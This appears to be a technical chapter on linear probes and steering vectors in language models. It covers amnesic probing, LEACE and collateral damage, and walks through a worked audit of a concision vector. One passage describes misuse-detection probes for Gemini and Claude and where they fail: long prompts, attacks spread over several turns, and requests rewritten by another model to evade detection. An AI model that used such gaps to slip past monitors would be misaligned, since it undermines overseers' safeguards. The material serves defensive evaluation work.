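*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, so the task is a poor imitation of the real one.

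A developer can instead design the control around the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but breaks any other link between state and label. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For a deception probe, a developer could shuffle labels among conversations of similar length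 or on the same topic.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can also detect a property that the model doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

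BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
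| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe for phrase starts did far better than the 59 per cent expected from guessing, yet removing the property did no harm. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the damage from removal, though six is a small sample. The model may also have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did lower its score by about one point.

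The top row shows why the random control matters. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly everything, and removing 738 at random did almost as much damage as removing those chosen for grammatical relations. The fall from 94 to 7 per cent therefore doesn't prove that BERT depends on grammatical relations.

Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check whether removing a property also removed other information. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This restored word prediction accuracy to between 93 and 97 per cent for most properties, but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

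### Why the best detector is a different direction

Ablating a probe's weights usually leaves some of the concept behind, because the weight vector differs from the vector between the groups of examples with and without the concept. For example, removing information about phrase starts took 18 rounds of probe training and ablation, even though a phrase start is a yes-or-no property.

Suppose that examples with a concept differ from the others by d = (1, 0) on average, and that within each group the activations vary with covariance

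Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The second component has the same average in both groups, but it rises and falls with the first, so a probe can cancel much of the noise in the first by subtracting 0.8 times the second. The best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹d, which here point along (1, −0.8). If the activations are normally distributed, this probe has an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for d.

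Ablating the probe's direction leaves a difference of (0.39, 0.49) between the group averages, which a new probe can detect. Ablating d, the direction in which the averages differ, leaves no difference. Steering along the probe's weights also lowers the second component, although the concept doesn't involve it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this split in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions

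w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix. At low values of λ the direction makes full use of the covariance, and as λ grows it approaches the difference in means. They used each direction both as a probe and to steer the model toward truthfulness or positive sentiment. To make the steering comparable, they adjusted the strength until every direction caused the same average KL divergence on neutral sentences.

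The best probes detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best along directions closer to the difference in means in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did.

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 per cent more effect. When the probe and the steering test used matching texts, this gain shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models. The best probe and the best steering direction still differed, as they did in 59 of 60 combinations in a test across layers.

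These results are also relevant to COAST, because its least disruptive edit has the same form as the best probe, Σ⁻¹v. If Σ accurately predicted how much an edit disturbs a model's output, directions near the probe should have steered better at an equal side effect, but for truthfulness they steered worse. The comparison is loose, since COAST estimates Σ from web text and Sadeghi and Becker estimate it from labelled examples. Measuring side effects by the divergence on neutral sentences can also miss changes in refusals, as a KL filter can.

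Moving a probe's own score by steering doesn't show that the direction edits the concept cleanly. *RAPTOR* (2026) chose steering strengths to push a probe's probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001, and this succeeded almost every time. Success is close to inevitable, because adding a multiple of w to the activations changes w·h by definition. The median strength was between about 4 and 12, depending on the dataset, but some cases needed as much as 249. A developer can only tell from the model's replies whether the behaviour changed and how much collateral damage the steering did.

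Conditional steering can use both kinds of direction, with a probe as the gate that decides when to steer and the difference in means as the steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker used this method to steer models to admit that they didn't know the answers to trivia questions. Without the gate, steering raised the share of uncertain wrong answers that became admissions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, but the increase for confident wrong answers was only 2 to 5 points. It also made Llama withhold 7 per cent of its correct answers. The gate reduced that share to 2 per cent and kept 65 per cent of the gain on uncertain errors. In Qwen, it reduced the share of correct answers withheld from 3 to 0.8 per cent and kept 84 per cent of the gain. Gemma withheld few correct answers even without the gate.

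### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss (the standard training losses are convex), if and only if every group has the same average activation vector. For a concept with two groups, ablating the exact difference in means makes the averages equal, as do many other edits. LEACE is the linear edit that does this with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

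For two groups, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − d · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·d), with w = Σ⁻¹d

Here μ is the average of all the activations and Σ is now their overall covariance. LEACE therefore uses both directions from the last example, measuring the concept with the probe's weights and moving the activations along the difference in means.

Suppose the overall covariance is the matrix given above and the mean is zero. Ablating d turns the activation (2, 1) into (0, 1). LEACE turns it into (0.8, 1), because 0.8 is the best linear prediction of the first component from the second. The mean squared change across activations is 1 for ablation and 0.36 for LEACE.

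This precision is useful in amnesic probing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three ways of removing a property: the repeated probes that Elazar and colleagues used, LEACE, and mean projection, which is a simpler way to equalise the group averages. With repeated probes, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of three cases. This never happened with LEACE or mean projection, which gave very similar results to each other.

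The guarantee covers only linear traces of the concept. For example, the reading along some direction might always be 0 without the concept, and −2 or 2 equally often with it. Both groups average 0, so an ordinary linear probe does no better than chance, but a rule that checks whether the reading is more than 1 away from zero identifies the concept every time. Later layers of a language model are nonlinear and can apply such a rule. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the edit, so new inputs may still contain a linear trace.

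LEACE does not guarantee unchanged behaviour either. It changes the activations as little as possible while erasing a concept, but even a small change can switch the model between refusing a request and complying with it. Erasing the concept may also remove linked information that the model needs.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a link forces a choice. The paper studies image models that turn chest X-rays into vectors, which hospitals might share so that others can diagnose collapsed lungs. The vectors should not reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, but chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so the two are strongly associated.

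Suppose 80 per cent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 per cent of patients without a tube. If a diagnostic score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 for a healthy one, it would average 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for those without. Erasing the tube concept requires making these averages equal, which could be done by lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.6.

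| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The averages now match, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether the patient has a tube. The only other way to make the averages equal is to remove the diagnosis from the score.

In He and colleagues' experiments, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE, and diagnosis became less accurate. Their variant instead equalises the averages within each diagnosis. With a linear classifier, it recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept leakage close to LEACE's, although the diagnosis still partly predicts whether there is a tube. The experiments used images, but the proof covers vectors in general, so it would also apply to a language model's activations.

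### Testing what the edit should spare

An edit has to change the chosen property and leave the others alone, so a fair test measures both on the same example. RAVEL, a benchmark published by Huang, Wu and colleagues in 2024, does this with facts about entities. A researcher might replace the part of a model's activations for "Paris" that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French. One score measures how often the chosen property changes, and another measures how often the rest stay the same. Replacing all the activations would do well on the first score and badly on the second, and making no edit would do the reverse.

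A simpler test uses examples that don't contain the concept. Removing baldness from a photograph of someone with a full head of hair should change nothing. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image models, therefore defines collateral damage as how much ablating a concept's direction lowers a classifier's accuracy on images without that concept.

They tested this on photographs of faces and skin lesions. For the faces, the classifier had to identify the person's sex while they ablated one of 39 other attributes. The table shows some of their results for the image model DINOv2.

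| Source of the direction | Faces, AUROC | Faces, accuracy lost (points) | Skin lesions, AUROC | Skin lesions, accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 1.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 2.30 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 6.13 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 0.86 | 9.02 |

The support vector machine and logistic regression are linear classifiers, while AurA weights each dimension by how well that dimension detects the concept on its own. AurA detected facial attributes exactly as well as the difference in means but did about one twenty-fifth of the damage, so a developer could not have used detection scores to choose between them. The skin-lesion results are less certain because they average only four concepts, and the results varied widely across those concepts.

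The difference in means did badly here, probably because it includes other features that usually accompany an attribute. For example, most bald people in photographs are men, so the baldness direction contains part of the difference between men and women, which the classifier needs.

Low collateral damage may also mean that an edit doesn't do much. Zaigrajew and colleagues added watermarks that misled a classifier, ablated the watermark's direction in the image model SigLIP, and measured how much of the accuracy loss remained. On two pairs of image classes, 39 and 69 per cent of the loss remained when the direction came from a support vector machine, but only 11 and 19 per cent when it came from the difference in means. The support vector machine's direction did little harm to images without a concept, but it also removed less of the concept from images that had it, as in the two-dimensional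 example.

All these edits changed the final output of an image model, which fed directly into a small classifier. In a language model, layers after the edit could magnify the damage or restore what the edit removed.

### Probes that only read

A probe doesn't change the model's outputs, so it can cause harm only when people or automated systems act on its errors, for example by blocking a student's question about computer security or allowing a real attack.

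Most of a probe's alerts can be wrong when the target is rare, as with the gate in conditional steering. Suppose a developer monitors one million conversations, of which 100 involve serious misuse, with a probe that detects 95 per cent of misuse and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. The probe finds 95 real cases and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, there are about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of the alerts are correct. The AUROC can be high in both cases, so a developer needs to know the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

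In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured these rates for probes trained to detect cyberattack requests from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes in the table on short prompts and conversations, then also tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The bottom row gives the rates for Gemini itself when prompted to classify the requests.

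| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
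| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The simplest linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens, so a short malicious request barely changes the result when hundreds of thousands of other tokens are harmless. Using the highest running average instead fixes this, but long texts can then trigger false alarms because they offer many more chances for a high score by accident. This version also flagged 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security.

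The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected handles long prompts much better. It passes the activations through a small neural network, averages the results over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average, so it is no longer a single linear direction. It still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and 42 per cent of the attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

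In the example with a million conversations, a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent would still mean about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe's result for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini.

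A probe can still work when its inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies probes that detect when a model has mixed up which details in its prompt belong together. The researchers froze each probe after training, then tested it with new vocabulary, new distracting text and a different amount of interference. In all six models, the probe was still better at finding these errors than the model's own confidence. With two of these changes at once, it was still better in five of the six. These were controlled tests, though, and nobody tried to evade the probe.

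*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic tested as the first stage of a system protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, using almost no extra compute, and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

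In a month of testing on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system. Out of a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If only 100 of the million were dangerous, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes. But without the second stage, the developer would have to refuse all 55,000 or raise the probe's threshold and miss more attacks. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the system and found one serious weakness.

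## How to audit one direction before deployment

An audit tests whether one edit, in one product, does enough good to justify its damage. The order of the steps matters because a fault in the contrast set makes every later measurement misleading, and prompts used to choose a setting can't also provide an unbiased test of it. The example below follows a fictional team at a broadband company that runs a customer-support assistant on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The team wants to use a concision direction to shorten the assistant's replies. All figures for the team are illustrative.

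### Purpose, limits and a prompt-only alternative

The assistant's replies average 180 words, and many customers read them on a phone. The team would like to cut them by 40 per cent, but published results suggest that steering can't shorten them that much. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four open models along a direction computed from terse and verbose answers. The largest reductions in length were about 12 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 27 in Mistral-7B and 30 in Llama-3.1-8B. Beyond that, the models abruptly began to return empty replies. The study measured step-by-step reasoning, with only about ten prompts per steering strength, so the limit for support replies may differ. The team lowers its goal to a 20 per cent cut, to an average of 144 words.

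It then writes down how much harm it will accept, before it has any results to defend.

| Possible side effect | Limit (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Fewer greetings and less small talk | None |
| Fewer problems solved correctly | 2 points |
| More replies without a needed warning | 2 points |
| More refusals of harmless requests | 2 points |
| More answers to disguised harmful requests | 3 points |
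| Answers to plain harmful requests | About 1 per cent of requests |
| Empty or broken replies | 1 per cent of replies |

For example, customers need a warning that resetting a router erases its settings. No standard sets these limits, and a team whose customers rely on the line for medical alarms should choose stricter ones.

The team also has to try a prompt, and its wording matters. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, "efficient" shortened replies, as "concise" did, but hurt their apparent expertise and helpfulness less. Its win rates were roughly 34 to 38 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for "concise". The team's best prompt shortens the first reply by 22 per cent but the tenth by only 8 per cent, so the team has to continue the audit.

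### Checking the contrast set

The contrast set has 400 customer questions, each with the assistant's normal reply and a shorter version written by another language model. The team reads 100 of the pairs and finds that six have swapped labels and that in 30 the shorter reply is also brusque or leaves out a warning.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* that these faults do different kinds of harm. They deliberately damaged contrast sets for six behaviours, such as power-seeking and an interest in short-term reward, and ran the experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They computed each vector from 800 pairs and tested it on 200 others.

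Swapped labels mostly shorten the vector. If a fraction p of the pairs has the wrong labels, those pairs contribute −v instead of v on average, and the result is

v′ = (1 − p)v + p(−v) = (1 − 2p)v

Swapping 6 per cent of the labels shortens the vector to 88 per cent of its original length, and swapping 30 per cent shortens it to 40 per cent. The direction hardly changes, so a developer can make up for most of the loss by tuning the strength afterwards. Replacing pairs with random text had a similar but weaker effect. In general, steering still worked with 10 to 20 per cent of the data corrupted.

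Pairs that demonstrate a second behaviour are more dangerous because they turn the vector toward that behaviour. If u is the second behaviour's vector, the result is (1 − p)v + pu. Anderson and colleagues added pairs for a behaviour whose vector pointed in a similar direction to v. The intended effect changed little and sometimes grew, but the model also showed more of the added behaviour. Scores on a 100-question version of MMLU barely moved, so the added behaviour could easily go unnoticed.

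Anderson and colleagues tried to repair the vectors with a robust mean, which gives less weight to activations far from the centre of the data. One such method, by Lee and Valiant, removed most of the effect of random text and reduced the effect of swapped labels. It was unreliable when the two behaviours had similar vectors, and in one case it treated the good examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to the unwanted behaviour. Using ten times as much data didn't solve the problem.

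Concision and brusqueness probably have similar vectors too, so the team reads all 400 pairs rather than relying on a robust mean. It corrects the labels and rewrites the short replies so that both versions contain the same facts, warnings and courtesies. It can discard doubtful pairs and still have enough. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt refusal vectors from a tenth of the original pairs in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, and the average probability of the target answer changed by no more than 4 per cent.

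### Confirming the effect on new inputs

The team now steers at a provisional strength of 3 on 600 past customer messages, including some on topics outside the contrast set. Replies are 21 per cent shorter on average. The average could hide failures, so the team also calculates the share of inputs that move the wrong way, which Braun uses to measure reliability. Here, 9 per cent of replies get longer.

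To judge whether a reply is too long for its question, the team has a language model rate it on the five-point scale from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human ratings. The scale runs from succinct to verbose. Unlike a word count, it takes account of the length the prompt calls for, so two replies of equal length can get different ratings.

The team uses the same model to judge whether replies solve the customer's problem, so it has to check the judge for length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured this bias in reward models, which score answers when other models are trained. On maths problems from GSM8K, one reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama chose the correct answer over a wrong one 81 per cent of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56 per cent when it was verbose. An older and smaller model had the opposite bias, choosing correctly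 50 per cent of the time when the correct answer was concise and 84 per cent when it was verbose. A judge with either bias would make a concision vector look better or worse than it is. The team tests its judge on replies with the same content at different lengths and has people rate 100 replies as a check.

### Comparing with other directions

The team first compares the vector's effect with the usual baselines: the original model and random vectors of the same length, applied at the same layer and tokens. Neither comparison shows that the vector acts through concision specifically, because a vector for a related quality might shorten replies just as well.

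Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a test for this. A developer builds a second vector in the same way for a competing target and measures both targets under both vectors. The specificity of the vector v for target t, with competitor c, is

specificity = (score for t under v) − (score for t under the vector for c)

One test on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B compared prompts with vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework. Naming a framework in the prompt raised its score and lowered the other's, moving the two apart by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors moved both scores in the same way, and their average specificity was reliably below 0.06. At the higher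 of two strengths, between a twentieth and a third of the answers were word for word the same whichever vector was used.

Both vectors came from comparing an instruction to apply a framework with a neutral instruction, so their shared part was mostly the request to apply some ethical framework. Only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length distinguished the two frameworks. The main experiment used eight dilemmas, though two further sets gave the same result. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built by the same method, passed the test because they moved the model in different directions.

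The team's vector has a similar weakness, because all the short replies in its contrast set are rewrites and the long ones are originals. To build a competing vector, the team has the same language model rewrite the original replies in plainer words without shortening them.

| Vector added (illustrative figures) | Change in length | Change in plainness, 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average of 20 | −1% | 0.00 |
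| Plain wording | −6% | +0.24 |
| Concision | −21% | +0.05 |

Plain wording shortens replies by 6 per cent, so up to 6 points of the concision vector's effect may come from rewriting in general. The remaining 15 points are specific to concision, and the team continues the audit.

### Choosing one strength

The team runs a sweep of strengths on another batch of messages and plots the effect and the damage against strength, because they can't work out the right strength from the vector alone. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no useful relation between how far apart the two groups of activations lay and how well steering worked. Braun's measure of separation helps predict reliability, but not which strength to use.

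| Strength (illustrative figures) | Change in average length | Problems solved | Empty or broken replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88% | 0.2% |
| 1 | −8% | 88% | 0.2% |
| 2 | −15% | 88% | 0.3% |
| 3 | −21% | 87% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −26% | 83% | 2.1% |
| 5 | −71% | 31% | 64% |

Strength 5 gives the shortest replies because most of them are empty. Bhandari and Wade had the same problem with a rule that automatically picked the strength whose replies differed most in length from the originals. For three of their four models, the rule selected collapsed output as the strongest effect. They fixed this by excluding any strength at which more than 10 per cent of replies failed.

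The team counts broken replies using measures from *Selective Steering* (2026): perplexity, repeated four-word sequences, characters from the wrong script, and how much a standard program can compress the text. Repetitive text compresses unusually well, so the last measure can detect loops that the others miss.

The tests must also apply the edit as it will be applied when customers use the model. Bhandari and Wade steered only the latest token at each step of generation. A multiple-choice MMLU question takes one step, so the model received the edit only once per question, and its score stayed flat at every strength. When they steered all positions as a check, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 per cent. They replaced MMLU with maths problems that the model had to work through in writing. The team does the same and scores full replies.

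Only strengths 3 and 4 reach the goal, and strength 4 breaks two of the limits. In a finer sweep, the damage starts at about 3.5, so the team sets the strength at 3. It records the strength, model version, vector, layer, token positions, system prompt and sampling settings. If any of these changes, it tests again with new prompts.

### FaithSteer-BENCH as a published model

Ding and colleagues built their benchmark around the same principle of fixing one setting and then testing it under pressure. It covers eight behaviours, all tested with multiple-choice questions. For each steering method, they choose the strength

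α* = the α that maximises Q( P₁(α), …, P_J(α) )

Here P_j(α) is the average probability of the target answer on calibration dataset j, and Q takes a fixed quantile of these J values. A low quantile would favour strengths that also work on the hardest datasets. The strength then stays the same for every test. A method has to pass three gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | Average probability of the target answer at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the original model's; accuracy up by at least 5 points; variance across inputs at most 0.02 |
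| Ability | Accuracy on general benchmarks down by at most 2 points |
| Robustness | At least 80 per cent of the target probability kept in the worst stress test |

The six stress tests use a vector built from less data, a role for the model to play, an instruction to take a particular stance, different answer labels, a Chinese translation, and questions encoded as strings of letters and digits. The table gives the results for refusal, the behaviour for which Ding and colleagues ran all six tests.

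| Model | Direction | Target probability (gain) | Change in ability, points | Worst share kept | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Difference in means | 0.77 (+0.12) | +1.5 | 66% | Ability |
| | Probe weights | 0.77 (+0.12) | −11.3 | 66% | None |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Difference in means | 0.75 (+0.08) | −0.5 | 64% | Ability |
| | Probe weights | 0.75 (+0.08) | −6.0 | 65% | None |
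| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference in means | 0.66 (+0.04) | −1.8 | 76% | Ability |
| | Probe weights | 0.65 (+0.03) | −7.3 | 75% | None |
| Gemma-7B | Difference in means | 0.58 (+0.16) | +0.3 | 83% | Ability, robustness |
| | Probe weights | 0.64 (+0.22) | −5.3 | 72% | None |

None of the eight combinations passed the control gate, so none passed all three gates. Difference-in-means vectors preserved ability in every model, while probe weights never did. The average over the stress tests was much better than the worst case. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, steering with probe weights kept 98 per cent of the target probability on average but only 65 per cent with encoded questions.

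The robustness gate has a flaw that developers should avoid copying. With encoded questions, the target probability fell to about 0.5 in every model, the level expected from guessing between two answers, so the models may have been unable to decode the questions. Gemma passed with a probability of 0.48 because that was 83 per cent of its starting value of 0.58. Llama-2-7B-Chat failed with 0.51 because it had started from 0.77. The gate is therefore easier to pass for vectors whose effect was weaker to begin with. A fairer test would compare the steered and original models under the same stress.

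The cut-offs are also a matter of judgement, since Ding and colleagues chose them by inspecting results on separate development data. They chose the strength solely to maximize control, whereas the support team took the lowest strength that met its goal. The benchmark includes no tests of long conversations or combined edits, so the team has to design its own.

### How many prompts a test needs

A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 300 gives p = 0.00994, so 300 trials without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 per cent. Ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Both limits apply only to requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

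Detecting a rise in a failure rate takes more prompts. To compare two separate samples at the usual 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power, which means finding a real rise of the given size four times out of five, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts. Suppose the original model leaves out a needed warning in 5 per cent of replies. Detecting a rise to 10 per cent takes about 430 prompts per arm. Detecting a rise to 6 per cent takes about 8,150, because the number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

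You usually need fewer prompts if you give both versions of the model the same ones. Only the prompts on which the versions differ then provide information about the change. If steering breaks 6 per cent of replies and repairs 1 per cent, the net rise in failures is again 5 points, but about 220 prompts are enough.

A team that searches for unexpected side effects has to allow for chance findings. Testing the 67 behaviours from Ong and colleagues at p < 0.05 would produce about three false positives even if steering changed nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 97 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is one remedy. Holm's method, which Xu and Sun use, is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/67, the next with 0.05/66 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.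 The release limits don't need this correction because the direction has to meet all of them, so adding another limit can't make a harmful direction easier to approve.

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be too large to accept. Bhandari and Wade compared the collateral damage from steering in compressed and full-precision models. They counted the damage as equivalent if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay within 3 points of zero. The interval was −2.6 to +0.7 points for 8-bit compression, which meets this rule, and −6.7 to +3.3 for 4-bit compression, which doesn't. Both intervals include zero, but only the 8-bit result is evidence that the difference is small.

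### Measuring the three kinds of selectivity

The team gives both versions of the assistant the same prompts, none of which the team has used before. A direction passes a test only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the change stays within the limit the team set.

| Test (illustrative figures) | Prompts | Original → steered | 95% interval for the change | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
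| Problems solved | 2,000 | 88.0% → 87.2% | −1.9 to +0.3 | −2 | Pass |
| Needed warnings left out | 1,500 | 5.0% → 6.6% | +0.6 to +2.6 | +2 | Fail |
| Harmless requests refused | 1,000 | 2.0% → 2.3% | −0.5 to +1.1 | +2 | Pass |
| Plain harmful requests answered | 300 | 0 → 0 | Steered rate below about 1% | About 1% | Pass |
| Disguised harmful requests answered | 1,000 | 22.0% → 23.1% | −0.7 to +2.9 | +3 | Pass |

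The number of problems solved measures general selectivity, the disguised requests measure robust selectivity, and the other tests measure control selectivity. The harmless-request test belongs in the audit even for a style vector, because Li and colleagues found that vectors with no explicit connection to refusal also made models refuse more harmless requests.

Control tests should also include cases that the model already handles well. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied Llama-3.2-1B, which judged that every conclusion followed from its premises, even when it contradicted them. Steering seemed to fix this, with 100 per cent accuracy on contradictions. But the same vector reduced accuracy on valid conclusions from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent. It had mostly made the model say "contradiction" more often. For the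 support assistant, the equivalent cases are questions that already get short replies, such as when a shop closes. The team checks 300 of these and finds no missing facts.

Missing warnings rise by 1.6 points, which is below the limit, but the interval extends above it. Most of the lost warnings concern router resets and cancellations, so the team switches steering off for those two topics and repeats the test on 1,500 new prompts. The rate now rises by 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +1.3, and the direction passes this test. Because the team has changed the edit, it needs to repeat the other tests too.

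The team scores replies on 67 behaviours to look for effects that the limits don't cover. Eleven changes have p-values below 0.05, and five remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, including less empathy and fewer examples. The team repeats those five tests on new prompts and accepts the changes, except with upset customers. It could have used a forecast from the unsteered model to decide where to look first, and a KL filter to reject the worst settings with little compute, but it would still have needed these tests.

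### Long conversations and combined interventions

A small change in each reply can build up over a conversation, because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. The team simulates 200 conversations of 20 turns with each version of the assistant. Steering shortens the first replies by 21 per cent and the last ones by 27 per cent. The share of problems solved stays within the limit, but simulated customers have to ask for the next step more often.

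These conversations contain 4,000 replies per version but much less evidence than 4,000 independent replies would give. If replies within a conversation have a correlation of ρ and each conversation has m replies, the effective number is about

total replies / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2 and m = 20, the 4,000 replies are worth about 830. Analysing each conversation as one unit avoids overconfidence.

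Two edits that are safe separately may do damage together, so the team tests them separately and in combination. The team could keep its initial request for brevity in the assistant's system prompt.

| Intervention (illustrative figures) | Change in length over whole conversations | Broken replies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −12% | 0.3% |
| Steering | −24% | 0.4% |
| Both | −45% | 3.8% |

If the two effects simply added together, the reduction would be 36 per cent. The actual reduction is 45 per cent, with nearly ten times as many broken replies, so the two effects reinforce each other. The team therefore removes the request from the prompt.

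Steering can also affect a misuse probe that reads activations after the edited layer, because the concision vector may shift the probe's scores and make its old threshold unsuitable. The team therefore measures the probe's false alarms and missed cases again with steering on. When misuse is rare, even a small rise in the false alarm rate can produce more flags than reviewers can check.

### Releasing in stages and repeating the audit

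The remaining steps are ordinary software practice. The team first runs the steered model on live messages without showing customers its replies. It then shows steered replies to a random 1 per cent of customers, and later to 10 and 50 per cent. A setting outside the model can return the steering strength to zero within a minute. Before the release, the team rehearses using this setting and decides what will trigger it, such as broken replies above 1 per cent in any hour or one confirmed case of serious harm.

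In live use, the team can measure whether customers have to contact the company again within a week, which the earlier tests did not measure. Each customer now sees only one version, so the samples are separate. Detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 12 to 13 per cent takes about 17,200 customers for each version. The team sets the comparison date in advance, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant result would produce many false alarms.

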